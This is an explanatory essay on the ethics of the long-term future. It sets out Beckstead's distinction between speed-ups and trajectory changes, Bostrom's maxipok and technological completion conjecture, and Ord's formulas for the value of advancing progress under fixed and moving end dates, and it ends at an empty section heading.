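# Speed-ups and trajectory changes: when the timing and order of inventions alter where civilization ends up

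## What is the difference between changing when things happen and changing where civilization ends up?

An event can affect the long-run future of civilization in two ways. A *speed-up* brings forward a development that was coming anyway, without changing where civilization ends up, as when one laboratory finds a vaccine ten years before its rivals would have. A *trajectory change* is a lasting change in where civilization ends up, as human extinction would be. The distinction belongs to the ethics of the very long term, and it matters for practical choices, such as whether to fund science across the board or to hold back a dangerous technology.

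### Trajectories and three kinds of benefit

The philosopher Nick Beckstead explains the distinction using graphs in his Rutgers University doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He treats the world's development trajectory, a rough summary of how the future will unfold, as a collection of graphs over time. Separate graphs track how rich people are, what technologies they have, how happy they are, how science and culture develop, and how well things are going overall. Strictly, if chance plays a large part in history, there are many possible collections of graphs, each with its own probability, but Beckstead uses the simpler wording.

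Suppose a doctor cures a child's blindness. The *proximate benefits*, which are fairly predictable and fairly short-run, are that the child can see and will have a better life. The cure may also *speed up development*. The child becomes a more productive adult, the country's economy develops very slightly faster, and some technical or cultural innovation arrives a little earlier. The cure might also cause a *trajectory change*, permanently altering how some aspects of civilization develop, though nobody could say which aspects or in what direction for a single cure. Beckstead's extreme example of a trajectory change is the prevention of a catastrophe that would have ended humanity's prospects. A much smaller one is the loss of a species of dolphin that people loved.

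If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later. His work gave people some extra years of electric light, along with whatever those years did for the development of everything else, but it did not determine whether the world would have light bulbs. By contrast, the men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have produced a different document. It is hard to change now that a legal system has been built around it, so their eighteenth-century choices still affect what the government does.

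Whether an invention changes where civilization ends up depends on what would have happened without it. The philosopher Toby Ord applies the same test to scientific discoveries in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. A discovery may make life better at every later date, but if someone else would have made it some years afterwards, it leaves people better off than they would otherwise have been only during those years. The test is hard to apply because we can't observe a history in which Edison chose a different career. Beckstead says computers, candles, wheelbarrows and the printing press probably belong in the same class as the light bulb, but he doesn't argue for each one.

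### Path dependence, lock-in and existential catastrophe

The Constitution's history is an example of what social scientists call *path dependence*, in which something could easily have gone one way, went another because of an earlier event, and is now hard or impossible to change. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout suited early typewriters and stayed because so many people had learned it. A technology may be bound to arrive even though its form is still open. Somebody would have built typing machines sooner or later, but the letters could have been arranged differently.

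Beckstead has in mind effects that last much longer than keyboards. Few of today's institutions will survive unchanged into the far future, and if people can fix a problem now, later people usually can too. But they may not fix it if values have shifted and they no longer see it as a problem, or if a standard or convention has become so entrenched that replacing it isn't worthwhile.

*Lock-in* is the extreme case, in which an arrangement has become very hard or impossible to reverse. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, applies the word to events after which some distribution of power, set of values or institutional arrangement is effectively permanent. Its candidates include a permanent world government and the division of resources in space among those who get there. Whether any arrangement can last that long is contested.

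An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where "humanity" means intelligent life originating on Earth, whatever its biology. Bostrom lists three forms besides extinction. Civilization might stagnate permanently before its technology matures. It might develop mature technology in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", so that it achieves only a small part of the possible value and cannot feasibly fix this. Or it might start well with mature technology and then ruin its prospects. How small a part counts as "dismal" is a matter of judgment; Ord suggests at most about a tenth of the potential value.

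### Beckstead and Bostrom on what matters most

Bostrom argues that anyone acting from impersonal concern for humankind should mostly try to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", one without existential catastrophe. He calls this rule of thumb *maxipok* and bases it on the size of the future. If a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, at least 10^16 lives lie ahead, so lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

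Beckstead accepts most of this, including its low ranking of speed-ups. If humanity has a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, and then a 1 per cent chance of lasting 100 trillion, its expected duration is at least ten billion years. Cutting extinction risk by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years of civilization, whereas a realistic speed-up of technological and moral progress would amount to decades at best.

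This comparison leaves out every trajectory change that is not a catastrophe. Existential risk matters so much because a risk of x per cent lowers the expected value of the whole future by x per cent, and anything else that raises or lowers the value of the whole future by a fraction can be measured on the same scale. Teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might do so, if the difference persisted through social norms and political systems. Preventing extinction would be a far greater achievement than making the future a thousandth better, but it might also be far more difficult. Beckstead concludes that producing good trajectory changes and avoiding bad ones matters most for the far future, and that preventing catastrophe is one of several ways to do this.

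The argument is sound, but it shows only that maxipok does not follow from the size of the future alone. It does not show that small improvements in values or institutions last for millions of years. Beckstead admits that such effects are hard to foresee, since nobody could have predicted how long the effects of Jesus's life would last. Partly for that reason, Beckstead leans towards indirect measures, such as better education, science and political systems.

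In an e-mail that Beckstead published, Bostrom pointed out that many trajectory changes are already existential catastrophes, since becoming permanently stuck in a radically inferior state is one by definition. He also objected that weakening a principle can always make it more likely to be true, until all that remains is "do what is best", which guides nobody. The concept of existential risk is useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. Bostrom wrote that extinction is "quite dichotomous" and that many civilizations that start out good enough might approach the best possible course over time. He conceded that the concept would be less useful if plausible futures were spread evenly between the extremes, and that differences in global values and in the ability to coordinate might shift the long-term outcome by degrees.

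So the two agree on the definitions and disagree, at most, about the facts. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers a future that realizes 5 per cent of its potential but not one that realizes 95 per cent. The importance of attending to trajectory changes in general depends on how many likely futures fall between these, and on whether anyone can change them.

*Beyond Existential Risk* takes up the dispute at this point, with a case in which maxipok gives bad advice. Advanced bioweapons have created a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making civilization 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. The paper divides the effect of an action x, compared with a baseline b of doing nothing useful, into two terms:

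ΔEV = (P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Suppose a world government would raise P from 0.99 (P_b) to 1 (P_x) but lower K from 100 (K_b) to 95 (K_x), and that a future with a catastrophe is worth 0. The higher chance of survival adds 1 to the expected value of the future and the lower quality subtracts 5, so the world government reduces expected value by 4. Someone following maxipok would still choose the world government, because under maxipok only the probability of catastrophe matters.

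A defender of maxipok can answer that real choices seldom look like this, because surviving civilizations end up either close to the best possible or close to worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy and considers three possible grounds for it. The first is that decent societies converge on a near-ideal form, but an all-powerful dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid finding out. The second is that value has an upper limit and most surviving futures come near it, but badness seems to have no matching lower limit, so futures could still differ greatly in value. The third is that the best use of resources is so much better than any other that all other uses are worth almost nothing by comparison. The paper leaves open whether this is true, but observes that even if it is, different groups may control different shares of the resources, with some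 using theirs well and others not, so the future could be worth any fraction of its potential.

That last point seems the most damaging to Dichotomy, since it requires only a divided world, not a society that is mediocre throughout. It does less damage to maxipok as a rule of thumb, which is all Bostrom claimed it to be. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the same argument, objects that the heuristic may be quite useful even if the strong form of the principle is false.

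This disagreement has affected how people define "trajectory change". *Past and future trajectory changes* uses the term only for improvements to the long-term future made by means other than preventing existential catastrophe. Beckstead's wider definition works better for questions about timing, because an invention that arrives too early might end civilization or leave it permanently somewhat worse, and both outcomes change where civilization ends up.

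### Is a change of pace a change of trajectory?

Beckstead's ranking assumes that we can tell a speed-up from a trajectory change, but describing the trajectory with graphs seems to blur the distinction. If the economy grows faster, the graph of wealth rises more steeply and reaches each level earlier, which makes it a different graph. So if a trajectory is just the collection of these graphs, every change of pace is a trajectory change.

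We can tell speed-ups from trajectory changes by separating the states civilization passes through from the dates on which it reaches them. Ord describes an alternative to graphs over time, in which civilization's situation at any moment is a point in a space of many dimensions, including technological capacity, coordination and wisdom, and the point traces a path as the situation changes. Ord notes in a footnote that one then has to choose whether two histories that trace the same path at different speeds count as different trajectories. To distinguish speed-ups from trajectory changes, they must count as the same. If s(t) is the state of civilization t years from now, and everything happens a year sooner, the state at time t becomes s(t + 1). The graphs over time shift, but the sequence of states stays the same. A trajectory change takes civilization to states outside that sequence, or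 stops it before it reaches some of the states in it.

Speed-ups in this sense come in two forms. A *uniform shift*, which Ord calls an "advancement", makes every development arrive earlier by the same amount of time. A *permanent acceleration* is a lasting increase in the pace of all progress, and Ord reserves the term "speed-up" for this form. With an acceleration of 1 per cent, civilization achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, so its lead keeps growing. The light bulb test applies again. If the pace would have increased later anyway, increasing it now gains a fixed amount of time and is only a uniform shift. Ord suspects that this was true of the invention of farming.

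The objection does not go away entirely, because the timing of some events doesn't depend on how far civilization has developed. Beckstead gives the example of a large asteroid, which a more advanced society is more likely to have spotted and be able to deflect. He also offers a rough calculation about nuclear war. Suppose the next hundred years carry a 1 per cent chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1 per cent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear one, and a 1 per cent chance that a major nuclear war causes extinction. If humanity got through the same stretch of development in 99 years, the chance of war might fall from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent. Extinction risk would then drop by 10^-8. If the expected future is ten billion years long, a one-year speed-up would add 100 expected years of civilization. The inputs are invented, and Beckstead allows that someone else might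 calculate a loss of the same size. He claims only that the effects are unlikely to cancel out. A speed-up can therefore cause a trajectory change as a side effect, and the side effect may outweigh the earlier arrival.

### Timing that is not uniform

Moving everything forward together is an idealization. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord imagines the whole internal clock of civilization jumping ahead by a year. He contrasts this with advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, which would change "where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there". Bostrom uses the term *differential technological development* for a deliberate policy of trying to delay dangerous technologies and hasten protective ones. Such a policy can widen or narrow the *gap* between the arrivals of two technologies, or cause a *reordering*, so that the one that would have come second comes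 first. Bostrom suggests that this could matter a great deal, because a civilization that gains certain powers before it has enough insight and coordination to handle them might be doomed, while one that gains them afterwards might not.

The light bulb example suggests the opposite. If someone else would have invented it, and the same is true of every other important technology, then delaying one and speeding up another only changes when each arrives. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture makes a similar claim: all the important capabilities that technology could provide will be obtained unless research effectively stops. If so, can the timing of technologies still affect where civilization ends up?

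## How much is it worth to bring all progress forward?

Suppose a uniform shift brings all progress forward by a year, and each stage of development still carries the same dangers. The value of this shift is a benchmark for the other effects a change in timing might have. It can be enormous and still be small compared with the value of a slightly better chance of survival. It is negative under one plausible assumption about how civilization ends.

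### Lives lost to delay

In 2003 Bostrom estimated how much humanity loses by delaying space settlement, a loss he called "astronomical waste". An advanced civilization could support people with the energy from stars that now goes unused. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. If 10 billion people could live around each of them, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time. A century's delay would then mean about 10^23 fewer lives, or more than ten trillion for every second. If minds could run on computers powered by the stars, Bostrom's figure rises to about 10^29 lives a second.

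Bostrom concluded that people who want there to be as many good lives as possible should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though they seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could change the date of settlement by years or decades. If a billion years are available, a year's delay wastes a billionth of that time, while an existential catastrophe wastes all of it. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years, which is 1 per cent of a billion. The trillions of lives per second don't affect this comparison, because they multiply both sides of it.

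Beckstead makes the same comparison with a longer expected future. A one-in-a-million cut in risk then adds 10,000 expected years, which are worth over three hundred times as much as a thirty-year speed-up. Beckstead thinks humanity could achieve a cut that large, since it has already tracked most of the large asteroids near Earth, scaled back its nuclear arsenals and set up programmes to watch for epidemics. He leaves out any side effects that faster development might have.

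In both comparisons, each year of speed-up counts as about one extra year of civilization. Reaching the same point a year early adds that year only if civilization still ends when it otherwise would have.

### The area under the curve

Ord's chapter in *Essays on longtermism* (2025), a collection from Oxford University Press, makes the value of earlier arrival exact. Let v(t) be the value of civilization per year, t years from now. For a classical utilitarian, this is all the happiness at that time minus all the suffering, but Ord also allows for other things that might be valuable, such as equality, knowledge or art. Let v_0 be the value per year now, T the date on which civilization ends, v_T the value per year at that date, and v̄ the average from now until then. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve:

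V = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt = v̄T

The coming century is worth about 100v_0, so the whole future is worth (v̄/v_0) × (T/100) times as much. The first factor is how many times better an average year will be than a present one, and the second is the number of centuries to come. Ord thinks either could be a billion or more. He treats them separately because some ways of improving the future become more valuable as it gets longer, while others become more valuable only as it gets better.

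A uniform shift of d years replaces v(t) with v(t + d). To find out what the shift is worth, imagine extending the original curve d years beyond T, as if civilization had carried on, and then cut the area into three pieces:

- A is the value of the next d years.
- B is the value of the time from then until T.
- C is the value of the d years after T, which the original civilization never reaches.

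Without the shift, the future is worth A + B. With it, civilization skips A and goes straight to B. If the end date is fixed by the calendar, there is time for C as well, so the future is worth B + C and the gain is C − A. If the end moves forward by d years along with everything else, the future is worth only B and the shift loses A. As long as v changes slowly near the present and near the end, A is close to a rectangle of height v_0 and width d, and C to one of height v_T and width d. This gives two short formulas:

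Fixed end date: gain ≈ (v_T − v_0)d

Moving end date: gain ≈ −v_0d

Economists would call the fixed end date *exogenous* and the moving one *endogenous*.

For example, suppose that civilization is worth 1 unit a year for the next century, then 10 units a year until it ends, a million years from now. If all progress comes one year earlier, the hundredth year is worth 10 units instead of 1, a gain of 9. If the end date is fixed, that is the total gain. If civilization also ends a year sooner, it loses a final year worth 10, for a net loss of 1.

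The shift puts civilization permanently a year ahead of where it would have been, but its value does not depend on how long civilization lasts. Being a year ahead helps only while things are improving. In the example, each year after the first century is worth 10 units whether or not civilization is ahead of schedule. In general, the improvement at any moment is about d times the slope of the curve. Added up from now until the end, these improvements come to about d times the total rise, v_T − v_0. Any rises and falls along the way cancel out. If the future in the example lasted a billion years instead of a million, the shift would still be worth 9 or −1.

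The rectangles are good approximations for changes that anyone might bring about. Ord notes that if v changes by less than 5 per cent a year, the estimates of A and C are within 5 per cent of the truth for shifts of up to a year. Bringing progress forward by a full year would be a huge achievement, perhaps comparable to a year's work by everyone now alive, and even an unusually effective project might gain only days. The formulas also assume that civilization jumps ahead all at once. In practice it would pull ahead gradually, but this makes little difference.

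A delay is a shift with a negative d. In the example, a one-year delay loses 9 units if the end date is fixed. If the end date moves too, the delay gains 1 unit, because civilization gets an extra year at its present level and misses nothing later.

### Fixed and moving end dates

Whether a uniform shift is good or bad therefore depends on what finally ends civilization. Human progress doesn't affect when the sun will burn out, a large asteroid will arrive, or a supervolcano will erupt. Civilization's own development could also end it, through exhausted resources, accumulated bureaucracy, or war. Ord's simplest case is a technology like nuclear weapons, but more destructive and easier to obtain, which leads to extinction soon after its discovery. If every invention comes a year earlier, so does that one, and extinction comes a year earlier too. Ord compares this to skipping an early song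 on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

The end could also be something other than extinction, such as a global totalitarian regime that would make life permanently worse than it is today. The value of faster progress would then depend on whether it made that regime arrive sooner.

Nobody knows which kind of ending is more likely. The fossil record suggests that the natural risk of human extinction is below 1 in 1,000 per century, so Ord thinks natural disasters threaten humanity less than its own inventions do. That might favour a moving end, though a civilization that learned to handle its inventions could last until something external stopped it at a fixed date.

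Uncertainty about the ending can go into the calculation. If p is the chance that the end date is fixed, the expected gain from a uniform shift is

p(v_T − v_0)d − (1 − p)v_0d = (p·v_T − v_0)d

This is positive when p is greater than v_0/v_T. In the example, the shift breaks even at a 10 per cent chance that the end date is fixed, because a 10 per cent chance of gaining 9 offsets a 90 per cent chance of losing 1. Ord gives the same figure and considers this a promising way to defend the value of progress. If the final years were a thousand times as good as the present, the shift would break even at a chance of one in a thousand.

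*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a reply to Ord, argues that speeding up progress is a good bet. A civilization that destroys itself has probably not spread far, has probably governed itself badly, and has ended early. Futures in which faster progress brings the end forward should therefore contain much less value than futures with a fixed end date. The reply concludes that if the two kinds are equally likely, and people today can affect both equally, we should act as if the end date were fixed and speed progress up. It concedes that slowing down would be better if, for example, futures with a moving end date were fifteen times as probable and those with a fixed one were only ten times as valuable.

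I would put the comparison differently, because the total value of a self-destructive civilization's future does not enter into the formula.

If the end of civilization also comes earlier, a speed-up loses v_0d, which is one year at today's level for a one-year shift, however good or bad the rest of that future would have been. For a given probability p that the end is fixed, the value of a speed-up therefore depends on how the last years of a future with a fixed end compare with the present. At odds of fifteen to one against a fixed end, p is one in sixteen, so a speed-up breaks even if those last years are sixteen times as good as this one. A civilization spread across many stars would easily exceed that factor if we count how many people are living good lives, but this is much less certain if we count only their average quality of life.

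Civilization might also dwindle as the stars go out, leaving v_T lower than v_0. A uniform shift would then do harm even with a fixed end date. Ord therefore considers a temporary shift, in which civilization gets ahead of schedule for a while and later falls back onto it. This is worth about (v_e − v_0)d, where v_e is the value per year when the lead runs out, so it does the most good if the lead ends at civilization's peak. Its value doesn't depend on whether the end date is fixed or moving, because civilization is back on the original schedule by then. Bostrom's argument about space settlement concerns a temporary shift, since settling earlier brings the period of growth forward without changing how fast the stars burn out.

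Someone who thinks that the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives, and that progress will eventually end factory farming, will regard v_0 as negative. On this view, skipping a year at the present level is a gain even if the end also comes earlier. Ord accepts that this could be correct but points out that it is very different from the usual argument for progress.

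### Permanent acceleration and the chance of survival

A permanent acceleration by a factor g replaces v(t) with v(gt). An acceleration of 1 per cent, for instance, has g = 1.01. Civilization then passes through its whole original future in T/g years. If the end moves, it stops there, having spent less time at every level. If the end date is fixed, it has (1 − 1/g)T years left over, and spends them at a level of about v_T. Ord's results are:

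Fixed end date: gain ≈ (v_T − v̄)(1 − 1/g)T

Moving end date: gain = −v̄(1 − 1/g)T

The average v̄ replaces v_0 because an acceleration shortens every future period instead of skipping the next one. This raises the break-even chance of a fixed end date from v_0/v_T to v̄/v_T.

Raising the chance of survival raises the expected value of the future in the same proportion. If the near-term risk of existential catastrophe falls from 20 to 19 per cent, the chance of survival rises from 80 to 81 per cent, which multiplies expected value by 81/80, or 1.0125. If the chance of survival is multiplied by k, the gain is (k − 1)v̄T. Ord leaves the near-term risk out of the formulas, since it reduces the value of every other improvement in the same proportion. He also treats a future after a catastrophe as worth nothing. If it were worth a tenth as much as a future without one, the gain from preventing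 the catastrophe would be a tenth smaller.

The table applies these formulas to the million-year example.

| Change | Fixed end date | Moving end date |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift of one year | +9 | −1 |
| Permanent acceleration of 1 per cent | about +9 | about −99,000 |
| Chance of survival higher by one part in a million | about +10 | about +10 |

With a fixed end date, the acceleration is worth no more than the one-year shift, because the example contains only one improvement, due in a century, and going 1 per cent faster brings it forward by about a year. The philosopher William MacAskill made the general point in response to Ord that if value levels off, or reaches a hard limit on its growth rate, an apparently permanent acceleration is only a fixed lead.

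The possible loss is far larger. If whatever ends civilization also approaches 1 per cent faster, a million-year future loses about 9,900 years, nearly all of them worth 10 units each. The acceleration would be a good bet only if the chance of a fixed end date were above 99.99 per cent. But this depends on a strong assumption, because it is unclear what is left to accelerate once civilization has stopped developing. The ending would have to come from some process that still ran faster, such as the use of a limited resource.

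A better chance of survival is worth about as much as the one-year shift here, but only because the future lasts a million years. If it lasted a billion, the same improvement in survival would be worth about 10,000 units, and the shift would still be worth no more than 9. When v̄ is close to v_T − v_0, as it is if civilization spends most of its time on a high plateau, a shift beats an increase in survival only if d/T is greater than k − 1. For a species with a typical lifespan of a million years, moving all progress forward by a year is therefore about as good as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks raising the chance of survival by that much is far easier. A small group would struggle to advance science, politics and morality by a year, but Ord has guessed that work on existential risk has already reduced that risk by one part in a million.

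A uniform shift would be worth much more if value grew exponentially until the end. At a growth rate of r, almost all the value would lie in the final stretch, V would be about v_T/r, and a shift of d years with a fixed end date would be worth about r·d·V. At 2 per cent growth, a one-year shift would make the whole future 2 per cent better, which few reductions in risk could match. Ord doubts that value can grow like this over very long periods. If a civilization expanded in every direction at a constant speed, its resources would grow with the cube of time. If value grew in proportion, V would be v_T·T/4, and a one-year shift would improve the future by a fraction of 4/T, or four parts in a billion for an expansion lasting a billion years.

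Delay in settling space can also cause a loss that is not included in the simple formula. The universe is expanding, so some galaxies that are within reach now will be out of reach later. Ord estimated that each year's delay in setting out loses about one part in five billion of the reachable stars. MacAskill suggested that the loss could be nearer one part in a million a year if expanding alien civilizations are competing for the same space. For civilizations that start out a billion light years apart on average, Ord calculated a loss of about one part in 300 million. These losses are a share of the whole future, so they matter more the longer it lasts, and a year's delay could lose far more than a year of civilization. But losing one part in 300 million of the future is no worse than lowering the chance of survival by the same fraction.

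### Christiano's plateau argument

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar ranking by a different route, some years before Ord's essay on progress. People often argue that because progress has made life better in the past, more of it should be good for the future. Christiano agrees about the past and explains it by two effects. Better technology improves life at the time, and it helps people develop still better technology. Once we know this, the historical pattern gives us no further reason to expect benefits in the distant future, and we have to ask whether these effects will still operate then.

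Christiano thinks that bringing all progress forward will not make the distant future better, because material progress has to stop long before civilization does. He cites a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson: even if growth continued at a hundredth of its present rate, for a hundredth of the sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be worth vastly more than the whole of modern society. So our distant descendants will live after progress has ended, and an earlier start will not make them better off. If someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the following century would have been much more pleasant to live through, but everything after that would have happened as before, a hundred years sooner.

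Ord answers that arriving earlier still has value if progress eventually plateaus. In the million-year example, the plateau begins after a century, and a one-year shift still gains 9 units if the end date is fixed. If the plateau consists of a civilization on billions of billions of worlds, an extra year of it is worth a great deal. But the plateau stops the value of a shift from growing as the future gets longer, so the value of improving survival overtakes it. In Ord's view, Christiano's argument shows that reducing existential risk matters more than progress, but not that progress is as likely to be bad as good, which would require considering how civilization ends. Ord is also uncertain whether humanity will reach a plateau, mainly because it may not last long enough.

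The two are closer than this suggests. Christiano was arguing mostly about priorities, and he concluded that the balance between different kinds of progress matters about ten times as much as the overall pace. He also came close to saying that the end date moves, because he observed that humanity creates almost all the problems that could permanently change human affairs, so faster progress brings them forward at nearly the same rate as their solutions.

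### The gap in the standard case for progress

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord applies the result to a standard argument in economics. Science, technology and better values have made lives longer, freer and more prosperous. If quality of life keeps rising, bringing all progress forward by a year makes later years better on average and has a lasting benefit. People's lives would actually be better, so the argument doesn't depend on impatience.

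The argument works if the curve goes on forever, because each year then gets the next year's higher standard of living, and there is always a next year. Ord finds this uncomfortably like a Ponzi scheme that keeps passing on its debt and never repays it. If the future ends, civilization loses the year it skipped, unless the end date is fixed and it gets an extra year at its final level to make up for it.

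Historians can show that progress has improved people's lives, but their evidence does not show whether it is also bringing the end of civilization nearer. Ord concludes that the standard case therefore has a gap, and that economists who write about the value of progress need to state what they assume about human extinction. He does not conclude that progress is bad, and he does not estimate which kind of ending is more likely. The gap does not affect the argument that progress is better than stagnation, because giving up progress is different from delaying it by a year. But that argument gives governments no reason to speed up research that is already under way. Models in which faster progress changes the risk itself might fill the gap, though that would be a different argument from the one Ord criticizes.

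The break-even formula can also fill it if the last years of a long future are good enough and a fixed end date is likely enough. I find the arithmetic convincing, but it is about a different question.

The case for progress would then depend on an extra year at the very end of civilization rather than on better lives for the next few generations. That case would also rarely settle a practical question. In the million-year example, a one-year shift can gain at most 9 units, and a side effect that lowered the chance of survival by one part in a million would cancel that gain.

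### Who rejects the assumptions?

The formulas assume that value adds up over time and that a good year counts equally whenever it comes. The first assumption fits many views about population, including the view that total wellbeing matters and the view that the average wellbeing of the people alive at each time matters. Ord notes that it excludes views on which the value of the future depends on the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, or on which each extra person adds less value as the number of people who have ever lived grows.

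Beckstead defends the assumption with a story. World leaders decide to build an asteroid deflection system, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that people in an unreachable part of the universe planted life on Earth, and that these people were numerous and had wonderful lives. The leaders decide that the system is now much less important, because the universe has already contained so much value. Their conclusion seems unreasonable, which Beckstead takes as evidence that the value of one period does not depend on what happened in others.

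Some people will still think the shape of history matters: whether things get better, how good the best times are, or how much variety there is. Beckstead answers that avoiding early extinction would probably improve several of these. The implications for a speed-up are less clear. If civilization's end also comes a year sooner, bringing all progress forward by a year removes a year from the beginning and leaves the rest of the sequence unchanged, so someone who cares mainly about how good the best times are would see little harm in it.

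Strict *person-affecting* views depart further from the formulas. On these views, creating people who would have good lives is not good in itself, so an extra year of civilization in the distant future has no value of its own. Timing then matters mainly because of how it affects people alive now.

Many economists reject the second assumption and discount the future, giving less weight to costs and benefits the later they come. Ord accepts some of their reasons, such as that a sum of money is worth less to people who will be richer, but v(t) already accounts for this because it measures value rather than money. He rejects *pure time preference*, which gives a benefit less weight just because it comes later, and cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to the timing of benefits to others. Beckstead borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone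 leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, an injury in 10 years' time would count as over a hundred times worse than the same injury in 110 years' time. Some economists reply that without discounting we would have to spend far too much on future generations. Beckstead responds that this may be a reason to limit how much morality can demand of us, but it does not make the later injury less bad.

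Discounting can turn a speed-up from a net loss into a net gain. In the million-year example with a moving end, the speed-up loses 1 unit overall without discounting. If value is discounted at 1 per cent a year, the gain of 9 units is worth about 3.3, because it comes a century from now, when each unit counts for about 0.37. The lost final year is so far away that it counts for practically nothing. Ord agrees that discounting has this effect, but thinks it gives advocates of progress a troubling argument, because the argument works only by neglecting the people who live at the end.

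In *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a discussion on the Progress Forum, one participant's first reaction was to question the zero discount rate. Another suggested a rate slightly above zero, to allow for uncertainty about how long humans will exist. This avoids pure time preference, but a constant rate treats the risk of extinction as depending only on the passage of time. It therefore assumes that faster progress would not bring the danger forward, which is the point in dispute.

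## If every feasible technology will eventually be invented, what can still be changed?

When a government proposes to cut funding for a risky field of research, scientists often reply that the cut would be futile because somebody will develop any feasible technology anyway, and the more powerful it promises to be, the more people will try. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) reproduced in the forum post *Differential technological development*, Bostrom points out that scientists almost never apply this reasoning to funding increases. They could argue that the public should keep its money because researchers in other countries would do the work regardless.

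Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", civilization will sooner or later have "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. His 2014 book repeats the conjecture word for word. Bostrom thinks something like this may well be true, but he rejects the argument that trying to influence technology is therefore futile, because a technology's effects also depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances.

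### What the conjecture covers

The conjecture is about capabilities, and a civilization can often get the same capability from different machines. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg mentions the programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage conceived in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, long after electronic computers had made it unnecessary. Bostrom expects that when research is neglected, generally either the capability will arrive by an indirect route or progress elsewhere will make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

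The restriction to "important basic" capabilities matters too. EA Forum's short reference entry *Technological completion conjecture* leaves it out and extends the claim to every technological capability that the laws of physics allow. If that included every possible device, the claim would be false. As Sandberg observes, the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while a civilization has finite resources and probably finite time. A machine with 100 parts, each of ten possible kinds, could take 10^100 forms, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Some fairly simple machines must therefore remain unbuilt. Sandberg finds this objection uninteresting, because what matters is whether an advanced civilization could get any significant capability it wanted. But "important" and "basic" have no sharp boundaries, so a defender of the conjecture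 could dismiss almost any missing invention as unimportant.

Bostrom describes two ways in which even the restricted claim could be false. First, some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. The obstacle would have to be something like an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that engineers could neither develop by trial and error nor test in parts. A long series of feasible steps would not be enough, since it would only take time. Second, people might never develop a capability within their reach, even while continuing other research. A permanent and perfectly enforced ban on a single technology would have this result.

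### Dates, order and use

Let T_c be the date on which civilization obtains capability c. If the conjecture is true and research never stops, T_c is finite for every important basic capability. But these assumptions don't determine how large T_c is, which of two capabilities a and b comes first, or how long the gap T_b − T_a between them is. Two civilizations could end up with exactly the same capabilities even if one waited a year between two inventions and the other waited a thousand years.

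Some technologies depend on others, which limits the order in which they can be invented. Nobody could make telescopes without clear glass, or an electric telegraph without electricity. In 1714 Emanuel Swedenborg saw that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight. But Sandberg thinks that many technologies develop slowly and independently, which leaves their order highly contingent. Some also appear long after they become feasible. Sandberg gives the example of semaphore systems for long-distance signalling, and notes that the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts for his calculator accurately enough.

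The conjecture also leaves open what people do with their capabilities. Bostrom defines technology broadly enough to include language, double-entry bookkeeping and rules for running meetings, so a civilization that kept researching would presumably learn better ways to govern itself as well as better ways to make weapons. It might still not use them. Bostrom suggests that what happens once humanity has every important capability may depend on the order in which the technologies came, the laws and culture around them, individual choices and chance.

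All this assumes that research continues. If it stops for good at some date E, civilization will only ever have the capabilities for which T_c is earlier than E, so the dates determine which capabilities it ends up with as well as the route to them. A catastrophe that ended research in the next century would leave most of the list undeveloped. This would not refute the conjecture, which applies only if research continues.

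Research could itself end civilization, because a civilization that obtains every important capability also obtains the dangerous ones. Sandberg points out that nuclear weapons happen to require rare materials and expensive, conspicuous facilities, which nobody could have known in advance. If people could have made them by arranging household ingredients in a clever way, civilization might well have ended once the method became widely known. Bostrom suggested in a 2002 paper that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential catastrophe, with no time limit, below 25 per cent. In 2009 he warned that published estimates may be too gloomy, because people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it.

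A collapse that humanity survived would probably only delay technological development, since Bostrom finds it hard to think of one that would make rebuilding permanently impossible. A world government that halted all research forever would violate the conjecture's condition that research continues, as completely as extinction would. So the conjecture implies a single final set of capabilities only for civilizations that survive and continue research, and even these may use their capabilities differently.

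### Evidence from repeated invention

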